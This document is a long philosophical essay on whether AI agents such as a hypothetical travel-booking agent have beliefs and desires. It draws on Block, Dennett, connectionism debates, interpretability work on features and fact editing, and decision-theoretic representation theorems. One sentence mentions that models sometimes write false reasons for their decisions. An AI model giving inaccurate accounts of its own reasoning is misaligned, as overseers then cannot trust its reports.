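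Suppose the travel agent had a pushmi-pullyu state that meant, roughly, "the trains are unreliable, so book a flight". Unlike the strike detector, this state could track whether the trains were actually reliable. It would be on during the flood and off during a strike in another region, so the agent would get both cases right. It would still fail when the meeting was optional, because it doesn't represent how much the meeting matters. An experiment that varied only the news about trains would miss this failure. We could also ask the agent whether a colleague should meet a visitor at the station. If it can use what it knows about the trains to answer, that information is available separately from the instruction to book a flight.

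### Every complex ends in one decision

Researchers might find an internal state that is on whenever an agent books a flight. Switching it on artificially makes the agent book a flight even though the trains are running normally, and switching it off makes the agent book the train during a strike. These results would not necessarily show that this single state explains the behaviour without beliefs and desires.

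But an agent with a complex would have a state like this too. It has to choose one booking, and the state that records the result of comparing *V*(1 − *p*) with 60 will be on whenever it chooses the flight. Turning that state on by hand bypasses the comparison. We could also make a person buy something by stimulating the nerves to the finger that presses "buy", and nobody would infer from this that people buy things without wanting them.

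Millikan suggests that human intentions may themselves be pushmi-pullyu representations. Someone who intends to fly on Thursday has a state that guides her towards the airport and describes her Thursday, so that she can plan the rest of the week around it. She may have formed that intention by weighing several beliefs and desires. Finding a pushmi-pullyu state just before the action therefore doesn't show what produced it, and the researchers need to know what turns it on. In the five cases above, the state should follow *V*(1 − *p*) if the agent has a complex, and the word "strike" if it has the detector.

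### A conjunction of cues

A single rule can produce behavior that looks like the joint product of a belief and a desire. Suppose an agent books a flight during a rail strike if the meeting is important but not if it is optional. The effect of the strike depends on the meeting, as it would if the agent combined a belief about the train with a desire to attend. A rule that fires when an alert contains "strike" *and* the calendar entry contains "required" would produce the same pattern. The rule can be extended to fit more cases by adding "flood" as an alternative to "strike" and requiring the alert to name the user's own train line. It would still contain no credence about whether the train will run and no measure of the meeting's value.

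We can distinguish this rule from the complex by changing something the rule ignores. If the flight now costs 90 more than the train, an agent with the complex will take the train in the first and last cases, since 80 is less than 90, while an agent following the rule will still book flights. The rule's designer could add a cue for the fare, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten levels of reliability, ten values for the meeting and ten fares make a thousand combinations. An agent that represents the three quantities separately needs only thirty levels and one way of comparing them.

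Fitting beliefs and desires to the behaviour does not solve the problem. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers what simulated agents believe and want from the routes they take. The paper states that the program assumes their behaviour has a belief-desire structure, without which there would be no well-defined beliefs and desires to infer. Given the bookings that result from our conjunction of cues, such a program could still produce a plausible credence and desire.

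### Block's look-up table

We could in principle keep adding cues until the rule covered every possible situation. Ned Block imagined such a rule for typed conversation. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers picks out the ones in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

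The machine will converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. The same design would work for a robot as well as a machine that only types, because a robot could receive only finitely many distinguishable patterns of light and sound in an hour. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version that replaces someone's brain with a set of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists the possible sensory inputs, the movement to make in response to each, and the number of the sheet to open next. The open sheet is a single state that, together with the next input, determines what the body does. A travel agent built like this would get every row of our table right, and any row we thought of adding.

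Block's example of a machine goes further than Chisholm and Geach's objection to behavioural definitions. Their objection implied that different groups of mental states can lead to the same behaviour. Block holds that the machine has no mental states, though it behaves as if it had a great many. If he is right, no amount of sensible behaviour guarantees that there is a belief-desire complex behind it.

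Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations to store, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of entries at 10⁴⁰⁰ even for conversations of a hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he is criticizing is about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were simply the ability to respond sensibly, any logically possible machine with that ability would have to be intelligent.

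### The interpretationist reply

Block's machine seems to be a serious problem for interpretationists. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, requires only that a believer's behaviour be "reliably and voluminously predictable" in terms of beliefs and desires, and the machine meets this standard for an hour at a time. One response is to accept that it has beliefs. Pelczar defends a view of this general kind, on which the processes between a brain's inputs and outputs make no difference to what its owner believes.

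Dennett (1994) replies differently in *Get Real*, arguing that mere logical possibility does not matter. A cow could, logically, give birth to something exactly like a shark, but biologists do not revise their idea of a shark to allow for it. In the actual world, Dennett says, only a thinking agent will ever pass Block's test. He adds that looking up an answer can be a sign of foresight. Navigators go to sea with a book of astronomical calculations that somebody did beforehand. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to things people might say, the replies would still have been witty, and still his. In practice, a giant table of clever responses would be the stored work of some intelligent agent.

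That seems right about Wilde, who did the thinking himself. It is less clear that it supports crediting the machine with intelligence, because Block already agrees that there is intelligence behind the machine's replies but credits it to the programmers. Dennett concedes that inspecting such a machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. Learning that someone has beliefs and desires does little to show that the *travel agent* has them.

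Block and Dennett disagree less than this suggests. Block reports that Dennett, commenting on an early version of the argument in 1978, favoured adding the condition that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The table fails this condition because every extra sentence multiplies its size. Block objects that human brains may fail it too, if they only postpone the exponential growth for long enough to be useful. He also points out that the condition is about how a system produces its behaviour, so anyone who accepts it has accepted his main conclusion.

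Interpretationists can more easily deny that the strike detector has beliefs and desires. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Ascribing this belief and desire correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we knew that already. Similarly, we could describe the strike detector as wanting the user at her meeting and believing that the trains have stopped. Where this description predicted correctly, it would add nothing to what the rule about "strike" already predicts, and it would predict wrongly in the case of the flood.

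### What a discriminating test needs

Language models are not look-up tables, at least not in general. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this limitation to assess experiments on real models. In one experiment, researchers trained Othello-GPT on games from which they had removed a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on games that included the missing lines, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A model that only retrieved moves it had seen could not have done this.

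But a system can generalise without having a belief-desire complex. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT chooses moves using thousands of one-shot rules instead of a few general principles. A travel agent could work the same way, with separate rules for strikes, floods, board meetings and birthdays. It would handle many new alerts but have no general way to combine news about the trains with the importance of a meeting.

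A test therefore has to use new combinations of beliefs and desires, as well as new wording. Suppose experimenters train an agent on thirty of the hundred combinations of ten levels of *p* and ten values of *V*. They first check that it responds correctly to each level and each value in at least one training case. They then work out what it should book in the other seventy and compare that with what it does book. A list of stored responses has no entry for those cases. Cue rules would get some of them right, particularly where the trains are nearly certain to run or the meeting hardly matters, so the informative cases are those near the threshold. For example, if *V* is 150, the agent should book the flight when *p* is 0.5 and the train when *p* is 0.7.

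The agent should also be able to use the same belief for a different purpose. Dennett imagines improving a thermostat step by step. At first its one state could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say it is about heat. Then it gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, its states can arise in more ways and affect more decisions, until it is hard to see what they could be about except the temperature of that room. Similarly, the travel agent could learn from a photograph that the track is flooded, then have to decide whether a visitor should wait at the station. If it had learned to book flights only by reacting to the wording of alerts, there would be no reason to expect it to get this right.

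## Whether each belief and desire must be a separate state inside the system

If an agent's belief about the trains can change while its desire about the meeting stays the same, it is tempting to picture the two as separate items inside the agent, like cards in a filing cabinet. Nothing in a neural network looks much like a card. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a drastic conclusion from this: if human memory works the way certain neural networks do, there are no such things as beliefs. (This is William Ramsey, not the logician Frank Ramsey.)

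They were writing about people, and they did not argue that human memory does work that way. But a language model is a neural network, so their argument may apply more directly to AI than to people.

### What ordinary psychology assumes

Ramsey and colleagues claim that everyday explanations of behaviour rely on *propositional modularity*, the assumption that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with a content and its own role in causing actions and further beliefs.

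By "separate", Ramsey, Stich and Garon mean that someone can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. They accept that nobody could have this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, so their assumption is compatible with a good deal of Davidson's holism. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds the qualification that beliefs seem to come and go in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him.

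The assumption about causes matters more to the argument. Suppose Alice goes to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would have been enough to make her go. We normally assume there is a fact about which desire made her go. Similarly, suppose Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he may have used only one of them.

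Older computer models of memory store each proposition separately. In a *semantic network*, each proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the other propositions. If a search through memory finishes without reaching a node, that node's proposition played no part in the result.

### Two small networks

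Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that performs some of the same tasks without such nodes. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network then correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in the training set.

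Everything the network learned is stored in 73 numbers: 64 weights leading into the hidden units, four leading out of them, and a bias (a fixed adjustment) for each of the five hidden and output units. Many of these numbers contribute to every judgement, and each carries information about many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur contributed to a particular judgement.

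They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many places, and no particular difference stores the fact about eggs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sentences will usually differ throughout if they start from different random weights. But that variation supports another of their points, that indefinitely many networks could store the fact that dogs have fur and may have nothing else in common that a theory of networks could describe. Ordinary psychology, however, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about which we can generalise.

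The argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary psychology is committed to propositional modularity.
2. No distinct part or state of a network like A is the belief that dogs have fur.
3. So no single belief can be the cause of what such a network does while another lies idle.
4. If human memory works like this, nothing in people's heads is close enough to what ordinary psychology calls a belief, and there are no beliefs.

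The last step depends on how wrong a theory can be before we should conclude that the things it describes do not exist. Chemists who rejected the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, concluded that there was no phlogiston, but astronomers who rejected Ptolemy's theory concluded only that he had been wrong about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding such cases and call the decision a "judgment call". Stich later lost confidence in this step. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he came to suspect that the claim that there are no beliefs is neither true nor false, because nothing determines what the word "belief" refers to if the theory behind it is badly wrong.

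Even if we reject the last step, the third step would be a serious problem for attributing a set of beliefs and desires to an AI agent. If nothing in the agent can vary specifically with what it believes about the trains, its actions can't depend on that belief in combination with others.

### Separate states without separate parts

Egan accepts that many networks have no separate parts for separate propositions but denies that the third step follows, because a state spread over a whole network can still be a cause. Egan compares such a state with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists can call the cause of the disease even if the molecules that make it up form no significant unit in biochemistry. The example fits poorly, since the sickle-cell mutation changes a single letter of DNA and is therefore very local. A better example, which Ramsey and colleagues discuss, is a computer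 that scatters the parts of a sentence all over its memory. Someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden scheme of this sort in neural networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics must show that one is likely.

Such a scheme can be simple. Suppose the travel agent tracks how reliable the trains are, *r*, and how much the meeting matters, *m*, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It has two storage units. One holds the sum of *r* and *m* and the other holds their difference, so neither unit holds *r* or *m* alone.

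| Situation | *r* | *m* | Unit 1 (*r* + *m*) | Unit 2 (*r* − *m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Trains become less reliable | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| Meeting matters more instead | 7 | 9 | 16 | −2 |

Bad news about the trains lowers both units by the same amount, while a more important meeting raises one and lowers the other. Neither unit is the belief or the desire, but each attitude can change without the other, and the agent can recover *r* by averaging the two units. So the lack of a separate part does not show that there is no separate state. It doesn't follow that Network A works this way, but Egan reports that Forster and Saidel built a simple network in which one distributed representation could be added or deleted.

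Other critics suggested that the beliefs are patterns of activation. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this leaves out standing beliefs, since the network has only one pattern of activation at a time. A standing belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce a pattern. Ramsey and colleagues object that we can't make sense of one such disposition contributing to a conclusion while another stays idle, whereas Clouseau might reach a conclusion using only one of his beliefs about the hotel and the train.

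That may be right about Network A, but Clouseau's problem doesn't arise for Network A, because it evaluates one sentence in a single pass. In a system that reasons in several steps, a stored fact may become active at one step and affect the next, and then we can at least ask which facts became active.

Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs were causes without finding separate parts inside the system. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but they would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause. Stich objects that this test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion only because of his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so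 Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

An experimenter with full access to a network could sometimes get round this. They would record what the network computed about the hotel on the original run, then remove the information about the train while holding the information about the hotel at its recorded value, so that it could not compensate for the loss. If the conclusion disappeared, the information about the train had been responsible for it. This test requires that the network's information about the hotel can vary separately from its information about the train, but as with *r* and *m*, the two need not be in different places.

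### Beliefs that nobody stored

Interpretationists can reject the argument's first step because they don't think a belief has to be a separate state inside the system. Most views that explain belief in terms of dispositions allow the same reply.

Even representationalists can't give every belief a separate state. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists usually answer that people *explicitly* believe the propositions they have stored and *implicitly* believe those they could quickly derive from them. A harder case is a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its code neither states that aim nor quickly implies it. The pattern results from many other strategies. If a representationalist counts such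 a pattern as a belief when it occurs in a person, it is no longer clear how representationalism differs from the views it was meant to replace.

So propositional modularity is at most a claim about a core of explicit beliefs. Even this narrower claim is substantial, and one well-known account of belief does not require it.

### One map instead of many sentences

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, asks us to imagine tearing up a piece of paper that records, among other things, that one Melbourne suburb, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. If the paper is covered with sentences, we may be able to tear off a strip that contains this information and nothing else. If it is a map, no scrap corresponds to exactly one proposition. Any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy, for example, will also show something about their shapes and the border between them.

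If the mind represents things as a map does, Lewis says, then "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the shivers. We could still say that someone walked east because he believed that Collingwood was that way, but we would mean that he did so because of his whole system of beliefs, according to which, among much else, Collingwood is to the east. Lewis therefore agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that a single belief might not have a causal role of its own. He draws no sceptical conclusion, because he thinks ordinary psychology leaves open whether beliefs are more like sentences or more like a map. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson also defended a map view in 1996.

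A map that carries all of an agent's beliefs is a single state in the sense that nobody can divide it into individual beliefs. It is not a single proxy state, because its contents can vary in many ways and the agent's behavior depends on them together with its goal. For example, suppose a delivery robot has a map of ten places and a separate setting for its destination. The map supports ninety journeys, from each of the ten places to each of the other nine. If the robot learns that a bridge has closed and marks this on the map, it will change every route that used the bridge, including routes it has never taken, and leave the others as they were. A robot with only a habit for each journey would have to learn the new routes one by one.

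According to a summary quoted in *Lewis's Strawman* (Margolis and Laurence 2002), Lewis goes further and treats the entire system of beliefs *and* desires as the unit that has content. Then even the destination might not be a separate state. The beliefs and desires could still vary independently, as in the example of *r* and *m*, and an action would still depend on both together. A robot whose only inner state was an instruction to turn left at the bridge would lack this joint dependence.

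The map view has an advantage in explaining how people update their beliefs. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the river and the direction from the mountain to the oasis. Someone who stored each fact as a sentence would have to work out all these changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, for the same reason, the map view makes it hard to explain how anyone holds inconsistent beliefs, unless they have several maps. It is also hard to draw a map that shows some lakes east of the mountain without showing how many there are.

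Margolis and Laurence object that maps cannot represent some things people plainly believe. They ask what feature of a map could correspond to the belief that this sugar would dissolve if put in the coffee, or to Sam's belief about what Cathy said Dave hoped. Language models often deal with such sentences. An AI travel agent may read that the trains will run if the union accepts the offer, unless the track is still flooded, and an ordinary map has no symbol for "if" or "unless". So a map could be the right model for what an agent knows about the rail network but not for many of its other beliefs.

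### Directions in activation space

A network's activations at one point can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension for each activation. Researchers who study today's networks often find that a *direction* in that space corresponds to a *feature*, which is a characteristic of the input or of the network's processing, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Ramsey and colleagues left it to their critics to look for such correspondences. Similarly, in the example of *r* and *m*, with one unit on each axis, the reliability of the trains is one diagonal direction and the importance of the meeting is the other.

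Chalmers describes how Templeton and colleagues looked for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a leading language model in 2024. They trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-encode the model's activations using many more units, with only a few active at a time. Chalmers supposes that the model used about 10,000 numbers per token, since the real figure is secret. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with around a hundred active at once. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

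A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. We can measure the overlap between two directions as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. For two random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

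This lets us estimate how much features interfere with each other. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and a hundred others are active at the same strength in random directions. Together they will disturb a reading of that feature by about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is tolerable. If 34 million were active, the disturbance would be about 58, which is too large to read the feature. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Real features do not point in random directions, and those with related meanings may overlap much more.

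Superposition weakens one of the replies from 1990. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, but that pattern can be the sum of a hundred features, each of which might have been absent. A feature can therefore be active on one occasion and inactive on another, as Clouseau's beliefs were supposed to be. However, most of the features researchers have identified seem to be concepts or characteristics of the text, whereas Clouseau's beliefs were whole propositions. These features also come and go with the activations, while Ramsey and colleagues were asking about lasting beliefs.

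### Changing one stored fact

For an AI agent, the answer depends on where it stores a fact. Facts in the context window, such as the travel agent's news of the strike, are almost as separate as the nodes of a semantic network, because an operator can delete the strike alert without changing the calendar entry. *AI Wellbeing* argues that agents built on language models meet a criterion for belief and desire proposed by Fodor, the philosopher who did most to defend the idea that beliefs are like sentences. But an agent can have a sentence in its context window without believing it, and the reasons that models write for their decisions are sometimes false. The text therefore doesn't always show which belief an agent acted on.

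Facts a model learned in training are in its weights, where they are much harder to separate. In 2022 Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-J, an early language model, stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations layer by layer to see which layers brought the answer back. A middle layer was especially important. When they adjusted that layer to favour "Rome", the model put the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

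An edit that gives a model a new belief should also change some of its related answers. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would book different flights, and an edit that changed only one sentence would look more like a new verbal habit than a new belief. But when researchers edited GPT-J to place the tower in Rome, the right consequences did not reliably follow. Chalmers, reviewing this work in 2025, calls the edited facts fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". This also counts against the view that GPT-J stored these facts as a map, because moving the tower on a map would have changed the answer about Rome along with the answer about the tower.

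Whether an edit disturbs *unrelated* facts depends partly on overlap. In a highly simplified model, a layer stores facts by turning one direction, for "the Eiffel Tower", into another, for "Paris". The smallest change to the weights that replaces Paris with Rome also shifts what the layer returns for every other subject. If *k* is the direction for the tower and *j* the direction for the other subject, both of length 1, then

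shift for *j* = (overlap of *j* and *k*) × (Rome − Paris).

With an overlap of 0.01, the other subject's answer moves only one per cent of the way from Paris towards Rome, but a closely related landmark might have an overlap of 0.6, which would move its answer 60 per cent of the way. The small disturbances from 10,000 edits in random directions would typically add up to √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is as large as an edit aimed at that subject. On this model, researchers can change one fact with little effect on distant ones, but will struggle to leave closely related facts unchanged or to keep making edits indefinitely. GPT-J was far smaller and less capable than the models of 2026, so it is weak evidence of how far they behave in this way.

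### What a reader can work out and what the network represents

A researcher may be able to work out a proposition from a network's activations even if the network doesn't represent it. For example, a program could use the two storage units above to report with perfect accuracy whether *r* + *m* is even. Nothing the travel agent does depends on whether the sum is even, so it would be odd to credit the agent with a belief about it.

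Chalmers distinguishes between the *information* a state carries, meaning what it correlates with, and its *use*, meaning what it affects. Either might determine what the state represents, and many philosophers now think a complete theory will need both. A probe, a small classifier trained to read something from activations, gives evidence about information. To get evidence about use, researchers have to change the state and see whether the system behaves as if the represented proposition had changed.

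To represent a whole proposition, a model must also represent which of its features belong together. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, and that features for both people and both countries are active. A researcher who has read the text can combine these features into "Greg lives in Italy", but the same four would be active if Greg lived in France and Anna in Italy. Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that activations for things that belong together share values in a particular part of the activation space, which could represent who lives where. They trained a probe that used these shared values to recover whole propositions such as the one about Greg.

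The travel agent needs something similar if it reads an alert that the trains are cancelled and the flights are running. Features for trains, flights and cancellation could all be active whichever was cancelled. If the agent represents the whole proposition and uses it, swapping which one is paired with cancellation inside the network, without changing the text, should make the agent keep the train ticket.

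## How far behaviour can determine beliefs and desires together

A single choice reveals little about what an agent believes or wants. If the travel agent pays 60 extra for a flight, we learn only that its expected loss from relying on the train, *V*(1 − *p*), is more than 60. The agent could value the meeting at 100 and have a credence of 0.2 that the train will be on time, or value it at 400 and have a credence of 0.8. The expected loss is 80 in both cases. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to separate belief from desire in ideally rational agents by offering them a carefully chosen series of gambles.

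### Ramsey's method

The method starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose a woman would rather have a novel than a pen. One gamble gives her the novel on heads and the pen on tails, and another gives her the pen on heads and the novel on tails. She would prefer the first gamble if she thought heads more likely, and the second if she thought tails more likely. So if she is indifferent between them, her credence in heads is 0.5. We can establish this without knowing how much she wants either prize.

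We can now use the coin to measure her desires. We give a holiday, the prize she likes most, a value of 100, and the pen, the prize she likes least, a value of 0. If she is indifferent between a bicycle and a gamble that gives her the holiday on heads and the pen on tails, the bicycle is worth 50 to her. If she is also indifferent between the novel and a coin toss for the bicycle or the pen, the novel is worth 25.

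With these values we can measure her credence in anything else. Offer her the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the pen if it doesn't. If she finds this exactly as good as the novel, her credence in rain is 0.25, because 0.25 × 100 = 25. In general,

credence = (value of the sure thing − value if false) ÷ (value if true − value if false).

The method assumes that the agent maximises expected value, cares only about the prizes and not about gambling itself, and understands the offers. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Davidson rejected the method because of the last assumption, since an interpreter has to describe the gambles in words and so must already know what the agent takes those words to mean.

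### Savage's theorem

A *representation theorem* states conditions on an agent's preferences under which we can describe the agent as having certain credences and utilities and as preferring whatever has the highest expected utility. Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage treats an *act* as a list that gives a consequence for every state the world might be in. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to being dry if it rains and to carrying a useless umbrella if it doesn't. If someone's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to states, and one assignment of utilities to consequences (apart from the choice of unit and zero), such that she always prefers the act with the higher

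expected utility = sum over all states of (probability of the state × utility of the act's consequence in that state).

Some of the axioms are demands of rationality. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. Others require her to have preferences about a very wide range of acts. Any pairing of states with consequences counts as an act, including *constant acts*, which have the same consequence whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider someone who thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everybody. Even a recent, weaker version of the theorem, which needs only two constant acts, requires an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and it is hard to see what that act could be.

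Savage needs these strange acts because they let us attach the same prize to any event, which is how Ramsey's method separated credence from desire. The requirement is less absurd for an agent that cares about only two or three consequences, because, as Elliott (2021) points out in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, for each one there may well be a possible act that guarantees it. An AI agent in a narrow test might care about that few.

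Even if the axioms hold, the theorem proves only that we *can* describe the agent in terms of these credences and utilities. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that it doesn't follow that the agent has them. An interpretationist might still infer that it does, but a representationalist would want to know what is going on inside the agent.

### Two agents who accept the same bet

Suppose agents A and B are offered the same bet. A has a credence of 0.5 in winning, and assigns a utility of 3 to winning and −2 to losing. B has a credence of 0.25 in winning, and assigns a utility of 6 to winning and −4/3 to losing. A's expected utility from the bet is (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 2) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and B's is (0.25 × 6) − (0.75 × 4/3) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Both accept the bet.

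If somebody tells A and B that the chance of winning is 0.2, and both believe it, they choose differently. The bet is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 to A, who refuses it, and about 1.2 − 1.07 = 0.13 to B, who accepts. Their beliefs and desires were different all along, but until then the differences had cancelled out in their choices.

Only news of a chance of winning between about 0.18 and 0.4 would have shown this. An agent accepts if its credence in winning is more than loss ÷ (win + loss), which is 0.4 for A and about 0.18 for B. If they had heard that the chance was 0.5, both would have accepted, and if they had heard that it was 0.1, both would have refused.

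We could also distinguish A from B without telling them anything, by offering to move the same stakes to a fair coin. A wouldn't care, since A already thinks the chance is even. B would much prefer the coin, which would raise the bet's value to B from 0.5 to 2.33.

### Lewis's problem of radical interpretation

David Lewis posed a more extreme version of the problem. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in any circumstances, but these facts are stated without words such as "believes" or "means". Could we work out what he believes and wants? Lewis was less interested in how anyone would do this than in what makes it true that Karl has those beliefs and desires.

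Lewis's answer relies on two kinds of constraint, which Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* sets out in detail. Principles of *fit* require Karl's states to cause roughly the actions that his supposed beliefs and desires would justify, and to change sensibly when he gets new evidence. Someone who is afraid of clowns, for instance, is disposed to run from them, even if he never meets one. Lewis thought that too many interpretations would fit, so he added principles of *humanity*, which rule out beliefs and desires that would be unintelligible in someone who had lived Karl's life. For example, we should not attribute to Karl a basic desire for a saucer of mud, even if adding some very odd beliefs would make that desire fit everything he does.

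Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, doubt that assuming an agent is rational is enough to determine its beliefs and desires from its behaviour. They imagine two versions of Karl, each of whom has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry and goes looking for the next one. The first believes it will be green and wants a green emerald. The second thinks it might be blue, and goes partly because he loves blue ones. If the evidence permits both attitudes, epistemic rationality doesn't favour either. Practical rationality doesn't either, because it rules out only combinations of beliefs and desires.

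Buchanan and Dogramaci also think that the two Karls could have all the same dispositions to act. This is less convincing, because the second Karl ought to pay more than the first for a ticket that pays out only if the emerald is blue.

The principles of humanity would be harder to apply to an AI system because they depend on what people normally want and find plausible. Elliott thinks Lewis would have accepted that Martians could have different basic desires from ours. Nobody knows which desires to presume in a language model, although its training on human writing may make human desires a reasonable first guess.

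### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

We could try to interpret Karl more rigorously by using a representation theorem. We would infer his preferences from his choices, check that they satisfy the theorem's axioms, and deduce his credences and utilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem makes this work, because each one leaves his beliefs underdetermined, doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or needs information that the interpreter can't get.

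Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson admired, has the first of these problems. It drops Savage's strange acts and has the agent rank propositions by how much she would welcome learning they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose a woman is waiting to hear about her job, and two interpreters describe her as follows.

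| News | Credence (first) | Value (first) | Credence (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Promotion | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Dismissal | 0.3 | −1 | 0.1 | −3 |

Credence multiplied by value gives 0, 0.3 and −0.3 on both descriptions. Both also rank every combination of outcomes in the same order. For example, learning that she will get either a promotion or no change is worth 0.43 on the first description and 0.33 on the second, but on both it ranks just below learning that she will be promoted. Yet on the first description she thinks no change is more likely than promotion, and on the second she thinks it is less likely. Her preferences therefore do not determine which she believes, though there may well be a fact about it.

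Savage's theory would determine an agent's beliefs and desires together from its behaviour, but only if the agent satisfied axioms that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think no actual agent comes close to satisfying. If having beliefs required satisfying these axioms, no actual agent would have beliefs.

Other theorists have repaired Jeffrey's theory by adding information. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions the agent is more confident in, but this is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she prefers.

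### What Lewis did not claim

Elliott replies that the trilemma does not apply to Lewis's view, which never needed a representation theorem. The theorems' axioms are stronger than the decision theories they belong to. For example, someone could have a credence and a utility for everything, and always maximise expected utility, without having preferences about all the acts that Savage's theorem requires. Lewis required Karl's behaviour to fit his beliefs and desires, but never held that Karl's preferences alone determine them.

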